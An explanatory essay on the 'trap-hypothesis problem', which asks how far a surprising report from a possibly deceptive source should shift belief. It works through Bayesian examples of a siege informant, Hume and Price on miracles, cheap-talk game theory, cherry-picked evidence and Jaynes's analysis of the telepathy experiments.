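# Implausible reports from a possible adversary: the trap-hypothesis problem

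## The problem: a report that seems false from a source that may be lying

The trap-hypothesis problem is a problem in probability theory and epistemology. An agent receives a report that it thinks is almost certainly false, from a source that may be trying to deceive it, and has to decide how far the report should change its mind. Commanders and intelligence analysts face this problem, as do detectives with a doubtful witness, readers of the news, and software agents that cannot tell whether a strange event is real or part of a test. The problem is hard because suspicion is often right. A surprising report from a doubtful source is more likely than most to be a falsehood sent to mislead. But surprising things do happen, and an agent that treats every surprise as a trick will miss them.

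Suppose a commander is besieging a fortress, and one night an informant tells her that the garrison has left. The garrison had food, walls and good reason to stay, so before the informant spoke she would have put the chance that it had gone at 1 in 1,000. The informant may be honest, or the enemy may have sent him to lure the besiegers to the gate off guard.

### The claim and the report

The informant's claim, H, is that the garrison has left. The report, R, is the event that the informant said so. The commander has observed R, but nobody in the camp has observed H.

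People easily forget the difference between a report of an event and the event itself. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, a chapter of a textbook for intelligence analysts, warn that having evidence about an event does not entail that the event occurred, and that analysts who forget this run into all sorts of trouble. An agent that treats a report as though it had seen the event itself has skipped the hard part, which is asking how likely this source would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

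The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much this can matter. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door and shows a goat. Because the host never opens the contestant's own door and never reveals the car, the other closed door has the car two times in three. A contestant who considers only that the car is not behind the opened door would wrongly give the two closed doors equal chances. Grünwald (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, concludes more generally that an agent gets the right answer by considering everything the source might say in each circumstance, and with what probability. So the commander needs to consider how the informant tends to report, as well as what is likely to be true of the fortress.

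### Four origins of a report

The report that the fortress is abandoned could have reached her in four ways. It could be the truth, if the garrison left and the informant saw that it had. It could be an honest error, if he saw a dark wall with no sentries and wrongly concluded that the garrison had left. It could be noise, unconnected to the state of the fortress, for example if a messenger garbled the name of the place or an informant repeated gossip in exchange for a meal. Or it could be a plant, meaning the enemy controls the source and chose the words.

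The commander may receive a false report because the informant made an honest mistake or because the report was planted. An informant with better access to the fortress makes fewer mistakes, but he does not tell fewer lies, and a well-placed liar is if anything worse than a badly placed one. Tecuci and colleagues note that analysts commonly take an informant's competence as evidence of his credibility, although neither entails the other.

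Lies also differ from noise. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people had to learn which of several invented news stations were helpful, random, lying or biased. They point out that an agent can safely ignore a random source, but that a source has to know something about the truth to lie about it. Someone who knew that a source always lied could therefore learn a good deal by believing the opposite, at least where there are only two possibilities. The commander cannot do this because she does not know which kind of informant she has.

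The trap hypothesis is that the claim is false and that someone planted the report to make the agent believe it or act on it. This is narrower than the hypothesis that the source is dishonest. An enemy can plant a true report to build up an informant's credibility for later, and a report that is only noise can be true by accident.

### Weighing the report

The rule for weighing the report is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Prior odds are the odds before the agent takes the report into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The theorem connects them:

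posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with P(R | H) standing for the probability of R given H:

P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]

The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". A ratio above 1 raises the agent's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

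First suppose the commander is sure the informant is honest. If the garrison has gone, an honest informant says "abandoned" with probability 0.9, since he may not get close enough to notice. If the garrison is still there, he says "abandoned" with probability 0.001, through honest error or noise. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Her prior odds of 1 to 999 become posterior odds of 900 to 999, or a probability of about 47%.

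One report has raised the probability that the garrison has left from 1 in 1,000 to nearly one half. It rises no further, even though the informant is accurate, because departures are so rare. Over a million such nights, the garrison leaves on 1,000, and he reports 900 of those departures. On the other 999,000 nights, he mistakenly reports a departure 999 times, so his false reports are about as common as his true ones.

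### A five per cent chance of a plant

Now suppose she allows a 5% chance that the enemy controls the informant. A planted informant says "abandoned" with probability 0.9 if the garrison is still there, and never says it if the garrison has gone, because an enemy that had slipped away would want the siege to continue. For simplicity, the 5% is the same whether or not the garrison has left.

She needs the probability of the report in each case, averaged over the two kinds of informant:

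P(R | H) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

P(R | not-H) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.04595

The likelihood ratio drops from 900 to about 18.6. Her posterior odds that the garrison has left are then about 18.6 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%.

| Fortress | Informant | Nights | Nights on which he says "abandoned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Honest | 950 | 855 |
| Abandoned | Planted | 50 | 0 |
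| Occupied | Honest | 949,050 | 949 |
| Occupied | Planted | 49,950 | 44,955 |

Allowing for planted men reduces the number of true reports only slightly, from 900 to 855, but multiplies the number of false ones by about 46. An honest man makes this false report one night in a thousand and a planted man makes it nine nights in ten, so even a few planted men account for nearly all the false reports.

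Of the 46,759 nights on which the commander hears "abandoned", her informant is a plant on 44,955. A single sentence from him has raised the probability that he is a plant from 5% to about 96%. The trap hypothesis has the same probability, because a plant in this example never says "abandoned" when the fortress is abandoned. Honest mistakes account for about 2% of the reports.

*Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) sets up the problem in the same way, with separate report probabilities for an honest source and a deceptive one. It explains the jump in the probability of deception by how surprising the report would be from an honest source. There is little for deception to explain if an honest person would very likely have said the same thing, but if an honest person would almost never have said it, deception becomes the better explanation and its probability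 should rise.

The 1.8% for the claim and the 96% for the plant come from the same calculation. Noor and Yang (2026) study the general version in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their agent puts some weight on the official account of how a source behaves and the rest on an alternative account, then applies Bayes' theorem to the mixture. They show that this is equivalent to updating the weights first and then using them to average the conclusions reached under each account. For the commander, the weight on the honest account falls from 95% to 3.9%. The claim has a 47% probability if that account is right and zero if the report was planted, so its overall probability is 3.9% of 47%, or 1.8%. She would still believe an honest informant as much as before, but she now doubts that this informant is honest.

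Noor and Yang also point out that when an agent doubts a source, the size of the two honest probabilities matters as well as their ratio. For an agent who fully trusts the source, only the ratio matters. If both probabilities are halved, to 0.45 and 0.0005, the trusting commander still arrives at 47%. The commander who allows for a plant arrives at about 0.9% instead of 1.8%, because honest men now make the report half as often while planted men make it just as often as before. Their everyday example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so out of character that the recipient starts to think about scams.

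### Being fooled and being unreachable

The commander can fail in two ways. She is fooled if she believes or acts on a false claim because an adversary wanted her to. She is unreachable if no report could convince her of the claim even when it is true. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. A commander who believes nobody is safe from lying informants, but she will keep waiting outside an empty fortress even when someone truthfully tells her it is empty. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services handle human informants, attributes some of their failures to believing trusted sources on implausible matters, and others to analysts who fell back on their priors when new evidence came in.

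Disbelieving a true report is not enough to make an agent unreachable. On 855 of the million nights the garrison really has gone, an honest informant says so, and the commander puts the chance at 1.8%. That is unfortunate, but she has reasoned correctly, and the report has moved her. Suppose a scout now arrives with the same news, as accurate as an honest informant and beyond any possibility of enemy control. On his own he would take her from 1 in 1,000 to 47%. Coming after the informant, he takes her to about 94%. So the informant's report did real work, even though she thought it 96% likely to be a plant. (A second visit from the same informant would do almost none, since a planted man would simply repeat himself.)

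Suppose instead that she had rounded the 1.8% down to zero before the scout came in. Zero odds multiplied by 900 are still zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent who starts out certain of something remains certain of it after conditioning on new evidence. Rounding off even this small a probability would therefore prevent any later evidence from changing her mind.

Intuition seems to be a poor guide to these quantities. Pilditch and colleagues gave 180 people in Britain a police case in which a suspect had a 10% chance of being a mob's hitman. There was also a 10% chance that the two inspectors on the case, who were normally reliable, were both working for the mob, in which case they would know the truth and lie about it. When both inspectors named the suspect as the hitman, the probability that they were corrupt should have risen from 10% to about 52% on the stated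 figures, but participants raised it too little. When both cleared him, it should have fallen to about 1%, but participants raised it. Only one in ten of that group recognised that it should fall. Participants were therefore too trusting when the report was surprising and too suspicious when it was ordinary.

Excessive doubt is not rare. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants and found that people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news. Judging a headline in an experiment is very different from judging an informant in a war, but the finding suggests that a general policy of more suspicion would lead people to reject more true reports.

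### Belief and action

Whether the commander should move depends on what she stands to gain and lose, as well as on the 1.8% probability. At that probability, marching the army through the gate would be reckless, but sending three men to look at it in the morning might be sensible. Noor and Yang separate beliefs from values in their formal model, where a signal changes the probabilities that the agent gives to states of the world but not the value it places on outcomes.

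It is easy to confuse how likely a report is to be true with what is at stake in acting on it. A commander who reasons that an ambush would be a catastrophe, and that the claim must therefore be false, is treating the harm a mistake would do as evidence. She makes the same error if she finds the informant convincing because she is sick of the siege. The stakes can legitimately affect her belief in one way, because an enemy who knows what she wants to hear will choose his lies to suit. But that consideration belongs in her estimate of how likely a planted informant is to say "abandoned", where she can put a number on it and argue about whether the number is right.

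## How likely is this particular lie?

The fortress calculation depends heavily on the assumption, not yet defended, that a planted informant says "abandoned" nine nights out of ten when the garrison is still inside. But a man working for the enemy could tell the commander many other lies: that a relief army is coming, that plague has broken out, that a tunnel runs under the north wall. If he picked at random from a hundred such stories, he would say "abandoned" with probability 0.009 instead of 0.9. With everything else unchanged, including the 5% chance that he is a plant, a commander who hears "abandoned" should now think it about 38% likely that the garrison has gone, instead of 1.8%.

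So she needs to know how often a liar would tell this lie, and his general rate of lying is not enough to determine that. Philosophers slowly worked this out in an eighteenth-century debate about whether anyone should believe reports of miracles.

### Hume's maxim and the reports of ice

The best-known case for disbelief comes from *Of Miracles*, a 1748 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His argument has four premises.

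1. Experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person believes things in proportion to the evidence.
2. Testimony is no exception. People trust witnesses because they have found that what witnesses say usually matches the facts.
3. Experience also teaches which events are rare. When a witness reports a rare event, experience of witnesses pulls one way and experience of the world pulls the other, and the rarer the event, the less the testimony is worth.
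4. A miracle breaks a law of nature, and a law of nature has uniform experience behind it. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as strong as evidence from experience can be.

Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that it happened, and he will "always reject the greater miracle".

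This reasoning also leads people to reject true reports. Before Hume, John Locke told of a king of Siam who enjoyed a Dutch ambassador's account of Holland until the ambassador said that water there sometimes grew so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the strange things he had heard so far, because he took the ambassador for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie". Hume tells a similar story about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says that the prince "reasoned justly".

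He did, up to a point. A man who has never been cold has no reason to expect water to turn solid, and he should want strong testimony before he believes it. The king's mistake was to be sure the report was false. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman uses this point against Hume. If uniform experience is a proof, in the sense that it makes the probability of ice zero, then no number of witnesses can raise that probability, just as no scout could help the commander once she had rounded 1.8% down to zero. If uniform experience leaves the probability above zero, then good enough testimony can overcome it, for miracles as well as for ice.

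Hume tried to keep the two cases apart in a footnote. He says the inhabitants of Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so their experience did not cover what happens to it there. Earman answers that every inference from experience runs from observed cases to unobserved ones, so Hume's reasoning would rule out all such inferences. He adds that the prince did have a little evidence that water might freeze, since he must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden.

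The king also ignored some evidence about the ambassador. A sober man with nothing to gain had told him something very odd, and Hume's maxim leaves out the fair question of why such a man would make up that particular story.

### Price's lottery ticket

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied to Hume in a dissertation that Earman also reprints. Price supposes that a newspaper is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon things, such as a man alive in his hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets. Each of these is rarer than a newspaper error. A reader who rejected all nine reports for that reason would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were wrong every time. Price's more extreme example is a lottery, where the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet even the most ordinary report of the result convinces everyone.

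The arithmetic shows why. A lottery sells a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number 1% of the time. When it errs, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 losing numbers. This morning it prints 483,201. If H is the claim that this ticket won, then

P(H) = 1 / 1,000,000

P(R | H) = 0.99

P(R | not-H) = 0.01 × 1 / 999,999 ≈ 0.00000001

The likelihood ratio is about 99 million. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives posterior odds of 99 to 1, so the reader should be 99% confident that 483,201 won.

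If a reader used the 1% error rate as the probability of the report given that the ticket lost, she would get a likelihood ratio of only 99 and conclude that the chance that the ticket won was about 1 in 10,000. But 1% is the probability that the newspaper prints some wrong number, which is nearly a million times the probability she needed, that it prints this particular one.

How badly this damages Hume depends on what his maxim means. Earman thinks that on the best reading it says only that testimony makes a miracle credible if the miracle is more probable than not given that testimony. That is true but useless. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's “Of Miracles”*, reads Hume as offering a method, which compares how often testimony of a given kind is false with how improbable the event was beforehand. On that reading the maxim is useful but wrong, as Millican shows with a lottery of 1,000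 tickets. He corrects it by using the probability of a false report of the particular event reported. For testimony to make an improbable event more likely than not, such a false report, supposing the event did not happen, must be less probable than the event itself.

In the fortress example, if the commander is sure that her informant is honest, a false report of "abandoned" has probability 0.001, the same as the garrison's departure. That is why her probability that the fortress is abandoned ended up just short of one half. With the chance of a plant included, the false report has probability 0.046, far above 0.001, so the claim stays improbable.

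Hume's original comparison works where there is only one way to be wrong. Millican gives the example of a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is wrong once in a thousand times, someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Price overlooked cases like this. He thought that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, whatever he reports is 90% likely to be true, however unlikely it was before. Earman shows that this holds for the lottery but fails for an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones. If a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten reports that the white ball was drawn, the probability that he is right is 1 in 112. He reports white whenever he mistakes the colour of a black ball, whereas his mistakes in the lottery are spread over all the numbers.

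Either the garrison has gone or it hasn't, so an honest informant at the fortress, like the witness at the urn, can be wrong about it in only one way. A liar has more than one lie to choose from.

### When the liar chooses

The newspaper's errors are random, and Price saw that his argument depended on this. He says people would believe at once that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate to believe it of number 1, although it is just as likely. Or suppose some friends have bet on a particular number. If a man who knows about the bet tells them that number was drawn, they will doubt him. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet, because he would have no reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

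Suppose that in the earlier million-ticket lottery, a friend who likes practical jokes tells the holder of ticket 483,201 that she has won. He gives out false results 1% of the time, as often as the newspaper does. Whether she should believe him depends on how likely he is to name her ticket when he gives a false result.

| How false reports are spread | Probability of this false report | Probability that she won |
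|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the losing tickets | 0.00000001 | 99% |
| One in 10,000 aimed at her ticket, the rest spread evenly | 0.00000101 | 49.5% |
| All aimed at her ticket | 0.01 | 0.01% |

In the middle row, just one aimed falsehood in ten thousand brings her from near certainty down to an even chance. Before she trusts a report because an error was very unlikely to have produced it, she has to be very confident that nobody wanted to produce it.

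The joker wants to see the commander's face when she hears the news. An enemy usually wants her to believe the lie, so he has to consider what she already thinks. A liar who cared only about being believed would tell her that the garrison has food for another month, which she half expects, and would hardly ever say "abandoned". Dull, plausible reports can therefore deserve more suspicion of enemy deception than startling ones, although they may need less support to begin with.

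*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models the limiting case of an unremarkable lie. A prey animal listens to a forest that may contain a predator and is randomly noisy or silent from one moment to the next. If the predator steps forward while the forest is already noisy, the prey hears nothing unusual, but a step during silence makes a noise of its own. If the predator moves only during noise, the forest sounds exactly as it would without a predator. The likelihood ratio of everything the prey hears is then 1, so listening more carefully will not help.

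Noor and Payró show that this strategy can work in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, when the prey starts out unsuspicious. If the prey is already wary, the predator must sometimes step during silences too, and with high probability. A wary prey then expects a dangerous forest to be loud, so the first silence reassures her far too much. Suppose the predator breaks nine silences in ten. Silence is then ten times as probable in a safe forest as in a dangerous one, and a prey who thought danger 80% likely now thinks it about 29% likely. From then on the predator moves only under cover of noise. In the class of equilibria they study, they find only one trace of the predator, which is that noisy spells become more likely to continue the longer they have lasted.

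### "Nobody would invent that"

If liars prefer plausible lies, an incredible report may be more trustworthy for being incredible. Aristotle lists this argument among those a speaker can use, in the second book of the *Rhetoric*. He says people believe things because they are facts or because they are probable, so if people believe something improbable, it must be a fact. His example is a speaker whom the audience shouted down for saying that the laws needed a law to correct them. The speaker replied that fish need salt, even though that seems incredible for creatures that grow up in salt water.

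The more familiar version of Aristotle's argument is about what people say, not what they believe: nobody would make up something so unlikely, so it is probably true. This is a claim about the likelihood ratio, and it can be correct. Suppose a planted informant is so afraid of being laughed at that, when the garrison is inside, he tells a besieging commander "abandoned" only one night in a thousand, no more often than an honest man says it by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 855, and her belief in the report rises to about 46%, nearly as high as if she had no fear of a plant. The king of Siam could have reasoned the same way, since an ambassador who wanted to impress him with lies about Holland could have chosen more believable ones than an elephant standing on a river.

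The argument's weak point is the premise that liars avoid incredible stories, which Hume gives reasons to doubt. He says people enjoy feeling surprise and wonder and passing them on, so a story can be believed because of the absurdity that should discredit it. He cites the many forged miracles that were later exposed. Religious enthusiasts may also tell a story they know to be false for a holy cause. Tellers like these are drawn to a story partly because it is incredible, so it is false that nobody would invent one.

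An enemy can use this argument too. If he knows that the commander trusts reports too strange to be lies, a strange report becomes his best lie. If he tells it nine nights in ten, she should be back at 1.8%. If she realises this and stops believing the report, he may stop sending it, and then it becomes credible again. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, describe the same spiral at a poker table. A player says that he has a strong hand. His opponent decides that he wants her to think he is bluffing, which he would want only if the hand were strong, so she folds. She calls him a liar, although he has not misled her about his cards.

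The spiral does not make the question hopeless, because a lie becomes less believable the more often it is told. Suppose the commander will march on the gate if she thinks it at least 10% likely that the garrison has gone. With the other figures unchanged, she will still march on a report of "abandoned" as long as planted men give it on no more than about 13.5% of the nights when the garrison is there. An enemy who could hold all his agents to one such night in eight could deceive her indefinitely. But each night he will be tempted to use the lie again, and if he gives in too often, she will stop acting on it. The argument from incredibility is therefore safest against a source who has never thought about his listener, and it becomes less reliable as the source gets cleverer.

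### What an enemy's message can carry

Game theorists have studied this back-and-forth as "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. The founding paper is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In its model, one person knows a fact, another has to act on it, and they want somewhat different actions.

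The simplest version of their model fits the siege if the informant is a baker who sells bread to the besiegers. He knows the garrison's strength, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The commander wants to bring a force of the same strength, but he wants her to bring 0.1 more because a larger army buys more bread. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to them. If she subtracted 0.1, he would add more, so she can't learn anything from exact figures.

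A cruder message can be credible. Suppose he says "weak" when the strength is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above. On hearing "weak" she brings the average of that range, 0.15, and on hearing "strong" she brings 0.65. When the strength is exactly 0.3, he would like her to bring 0.4, which is midway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 he prefers "weak" and above it "strong", so he has no motive to cheat. For any bias b, the boundary is 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. With a bias that large, she can learn nothing from what he says.

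A known enemy's interests are even further from the commander's, because he wants her to march exactly when she should stay. If the word "abandoned" made her at all more likely to march, he would say it whenever the garrison was waiting for her, and she would learn to disregard it. In equilibrium, his words cannot improve her decision. Her informant's report can help her only because he is probably not an enemy.

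An enemy can influence that probability. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel supposes that a listener does not know whether her informant is a friend or an enemy, and that she consults him many times about matters of varying importance. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time so that she believes him when he lies about something important, though she stops believing him once she catches the lie.

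A good record on small matters may therefore give the commander very little evidence that a man is honest. If a planted man would always tell the truth about fodder and the state of the roads, just as an honest man would, a dozen correct reports leave the probability of a plant at 5%. If he would tell the truth about such things only half the time, and an honest man always would, five correct reports bring it below 0.2%. How much the record should reassure her depends on whether this enemy would have been willing to give her true information to gain her trust.

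These models leave a puzzle, because lying to an opponent should achieve nothing if everyone reasons perfectly, yet in practice it often works. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) addresses this puzzle, starting from the Allied deception before D-Day. In its model, some senders always tell the truth or always lie, and some receivers believe whatever they hear or believe the opposite. Fully rational players know that these simple players exist but cannot tell whether they are facing one. In some versions of the model, rational senders exploit the simple receivers but do not fool the rational ones. In others, the rational players randomize their strategies, which protects the simple players too. A lie can therefore be worth telling to a listener who isn't credulous, because the sender knows that some listeners are. When the commander estimates how likely a lie is, she should consider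 how credulous the enemy thinks she is.

### Ignoring a report or inverting it

A listener who distrusts a source is right to ignore what he says when the likelihood ratio is 1, and to move her belief the other way when the ratio is below 1. Trpin and colleagues put trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where a listener at 0.5 disregards the speaker and a listener at 0 believes the opposite of what he says. In their example of the second response, a television weatherman forecasts rain so that he can have the golf course to himself. A viewer who finds him there in the sunshine takes his next forecast of rain as a sign of good golfing weather.

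Inversion requires an anti-reliable source, one who is more likely to say a thing when it is false than when it is true. A merely unreliable source will not do. For the commander, the question is how probable a plant has to be before her informant becomes anti-reliable. If q is the probability that he is a plant, the likelihood ratio of "abandoned" is

0.9 × (1 − q) / [0.001 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q]

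which equals 1 when q is about 0.4997, or very nearly one half.

| Chance of a plant before he speaks | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the garrison has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 47% |
| 5% | 18.6 | 1 in 55 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1 in 335 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 in 19,000 |

To decide whether the report should raise or lower her belief in what it claims, the commander should use the probability she gave to her informant being a plant before he spoke, which was 5%. After hearing the report, she thinks it 96% likely that he is a plant. Because that is well over one half, she may feel that she should now believe the opposite of what he said. But the 96% already takes the report into account. If she applies the formula again with q at 0.96, she counts the report twice, and it lowers her belief when it should have raised it from 1 in 1,000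 to 1 in 55.

Whether the commander should invert the report also depends on what a plant would say if the garrison really had gone. The example assumes that he would never say "abandoned" then, but an enemy who expected her to invert his reports might have him say it because it was true. If a plant says "abandoned" nine nights in ten whether or not the garrison has gone, her 1.8% rises only to 1.9%, but the likelihood ratio no longer falls below 1 for any value of q. She should then at most ignore the report, and never invert it, however sure she is that he works for the enemy.

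Even when inverting a liar's report is justified, it often yields little information. Trpin and colleagues open with Montaigne's complaint that if falsehood had only one face, people could take the opposite of a liar's words as certain, but that the reverse of truth has a hundred thousand forms. Inverting a liar's report about the lottery eliminates one ticket in a million. If the commander inverts "abandoned", she concludes that the garrison is still there, which she was already 99.9% sure of. Under the original assumptions, she would learn more if a known plant did not say "abandoned" one night. He keeps quiet about one night in ten if the garrison is there and every night if it has gone, so his silence multiplies the odds that it has gone by ten, raising the probability to about 1%.

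Real liars are also seldom consistent enough for a listener to find the truth by believing the opposite of what they say. The weatherman isn't certain what tomorrow's weather will be, so some of his lies come true. Trpin and colleagues simulated a listener who tries to estimate a coin's bias from its tosses while someone gives her misleading predictions. In the simulations, lies that the speaker only half disbelieved did more damage in the long run than outright lies, because they were right often enough to preserve some of the listener's trust. Trpin and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test on people.

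### True facts, chosen to mislead

A source can also deceive without saying anything false. Suppose the informant tells the commander that he saw no smoke from the kitchens, that nobody was standing at the north gate and that two loaded carts left at dusk. All of this could be true while the garrison is asleep inside. If he reported whatever he happened to notice, these facts are good evidence that the garrison has left. If the enemy picked them from a hundred facts about the fortress, they may be no evidence at all, because somebody could find three like them on almost any night.

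*Deception by cherry picking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. The listener doesn't know which. Someone tosses it 2,000 times and shows her 100 of the results, 70 of them heads. If he chose the 100 at random, they favour the heads-heavy coin by about a trillion to one (2^40). But even the tails-heavy coin gives about 667 heads in 2,000 tosses, so if he wants to show her 70 heads and 30 tails, he can do it with either coin, and the sample has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

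Now suppose that the 100 tosses were consecutive. The whole series contains only 1,901 such stretches, and he can do no more than pick the best. The chance that a tails-heavy coin produces even one stretch with 70 or more heads is less than one in a billion, while a heads-heavy coin is almost sure to produce one. The listener should therefore be convinced, even if she is certain that he is trying to fool her. The post conjectures, without proving it, a general theorem that an adversary's data still counts as evidence after a deduction for the length of the shortest description that picks out the chosen items. "Tosses 801 to 900" is a shorter description than a list of a hundred scattered tosses. Even without a proof, it is sound practice to ask for the whole of something, or for a part that the source had little freedom to choose.

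The standard way to handle selected evidence is to reason about how the source decides what to say, as the commander has been doing. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this can require more computation than any agent could carry out, even when the source never lies and its next remark is easy to predict.

Demski claims that a listener cannot have four reasonable properties at once. For every list of statements that a computer program could generate, she gives some probability to the speaker reciting it. She believes that what he says is true. She never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. And a computer could calculate her beliefs. Suppose she has all four, and the speaker begins reciting theorems of arithmetic. After enough of them, she is more than 50% confident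 that he will eventually recite every theorem. Since she trusts him, she must already give each theorem, including those he has not reached, a probability above 50%, and its negation a probability below 50%. A computer that could calculate her beliefs could then tell every theorem from every statement that the axioms refute, which logicians have proved no program can do.

Demski calls the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He says it applies even if no real speaker is perfectly honest. The listener need only regard perfect honesty as possible, because her beliefs on the supposition that the speaker is honest would then be impossible to compute. A milder form of the difficulty arises without infinite lists. Given the state of the fortress and the enemy's plan, it is usually easy to work out what the informant would say. But the commander has to work backwards from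 what the informant said to every combination of fortress and plan that might have led to it, and there can be far too many combinations to search. Demski grants that the ordinary method still seems compelling in practice, and says he has not found a convincing everyday case in which it fails.

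## Why more evidence from the same source may not help

If the commander doubts a report, she could wait for more like it. Suppose the informant returns every night for a week and says each time that the garrison has left. The commander now has seven reports instead of one, but an informant planted by the enemy would have given her the same seven. The physicist E. T. Jaynes studied this problem using a series of telepathy experiments. He did not believe the published figures, even though they overwhelmingly favored telepathy.

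### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested whether a woman named Gloria Stewart could read minds. In each trial she tried to name a hidden card that was equally likely to be any of five. Jaynes (2003) analyses the published results in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. He begins by pointing out that he was not there and can affirm only that a real publication reports the experiment, so he has observed only a report of telepathy.

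According to the report, Stewart made 37,100 guesses. By chance she would have been right about 7,420 times, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to luck) of 77. Soal reported 9,410 hits. Over so many guesses, a success rate of 25.4% instead of 20% is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

If Stewart was only guessing, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits is a decimal that starts with 138 zeros. That proves little by itself, since any exact total out of 37,100 is improbable. Jaynes therefore asks how probable the same total would be if she had just enough telepathic power to be right 25.36% of the time. The answer is about 1 in 210. (He picks the rate that fits the results best, which makes telepathy look as good as it can.) For n guesses with a success rate of f, where chance alone would give p, the likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy is

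e^(n × [f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))])

With Stewart's figures this is about e^314, which is more than 10^136.

Jaynes put his prior odds on telepathy at 1 to 10 billion. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of more than 10^126 to 1 in its favour. Jaynes says that a telepathy researcher who has done this calculation will react with anger and dismay when other people still refuse to believe.

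### Adding the deceptions

The calculation assumes that telepathy and chance are the only possible explanations for the report, but Jaynes suggests others. Someone may have made mistakes in the records. Stewart may have been having fun with the researchers, using a little mirror they had not noticed. The researchers may have left out her bad days, or they may have faked the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes, because for his purpose it does not matter who was deceived or whether anyone intended it. His deception hypotheses therefore cover much more than the trap hypothesis. He thinks there are perhaps a hundred that are not too far-fetched to consider.

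Let T stand for telepathy, C for chance, and D1, D2 and so on for the deceptions. Each has a prior probability P, and L is the probability it gives to the reported results. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T | R) = P(T)L(T) / [P(T)L(T) + P(C)L(C) + P(D1)L(D1) + P(D2)L(D2) + …]

The chance term is negligible. Jaynes supposes that each deception would produce the reported results about as easily as real telepathy would. The remaining Ls are then roughly equal, and they cancel:

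P(T | R) ≈ P(T) / [P(T) + P(D1) + P(D2) + …]

The number of hits no longer appears in the formula. The probability of telepathy can exceed one half only if its prior is greater than the combined priors of all the deceptions. Jaynes thought each deception alone was more likely than telepathy, so no number of hits could have convinced him.

Treating all the deceptions as equally good explanations is a simplification, since a few recording errors would hardly produce 1,990 extra hits. But the argument requires only one deception that fits the results, and someone who fakes results can produce any success rate.

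Some invented priors show how the verdict reverses. Suppose each of 100 deceptions has a prior of 1 in a million, or 1 in 10,000 in total, and telepathy has Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion. Suppose also that Stewart's reported success rate stays the same throughout.

| Guesses reported | Chance | Some deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1 in 146 million |
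| 1,000 | 68% | 32% | 1 in 3.1 million |
| 2,000 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 1 in 1 million |
| 37,100 | practically zero | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million |

The first 2,000 guesses rule out chance. Nearly all of the probability that chance loses goes to deception, which started out a million times more likely than telepathy. The remaining 35,100 guesses barely change the probabilities.

This is why Jaynes says that sensational data defeat their own purpose. If a reader already thought deception likelier than telepathy, then the harder a result is to explain by luck, the more strongly they will believe in deception. Jaynes also says that the evidence has "the opposite effect" to the one the researchers want. That is true of their reputation but not quite of their claim, because telepathy ends up ten thousand times more probable in the table than it was at the start. Its probability is still only one in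 a million, however, and the reader is now almost certain that something was wrong with the experiment.

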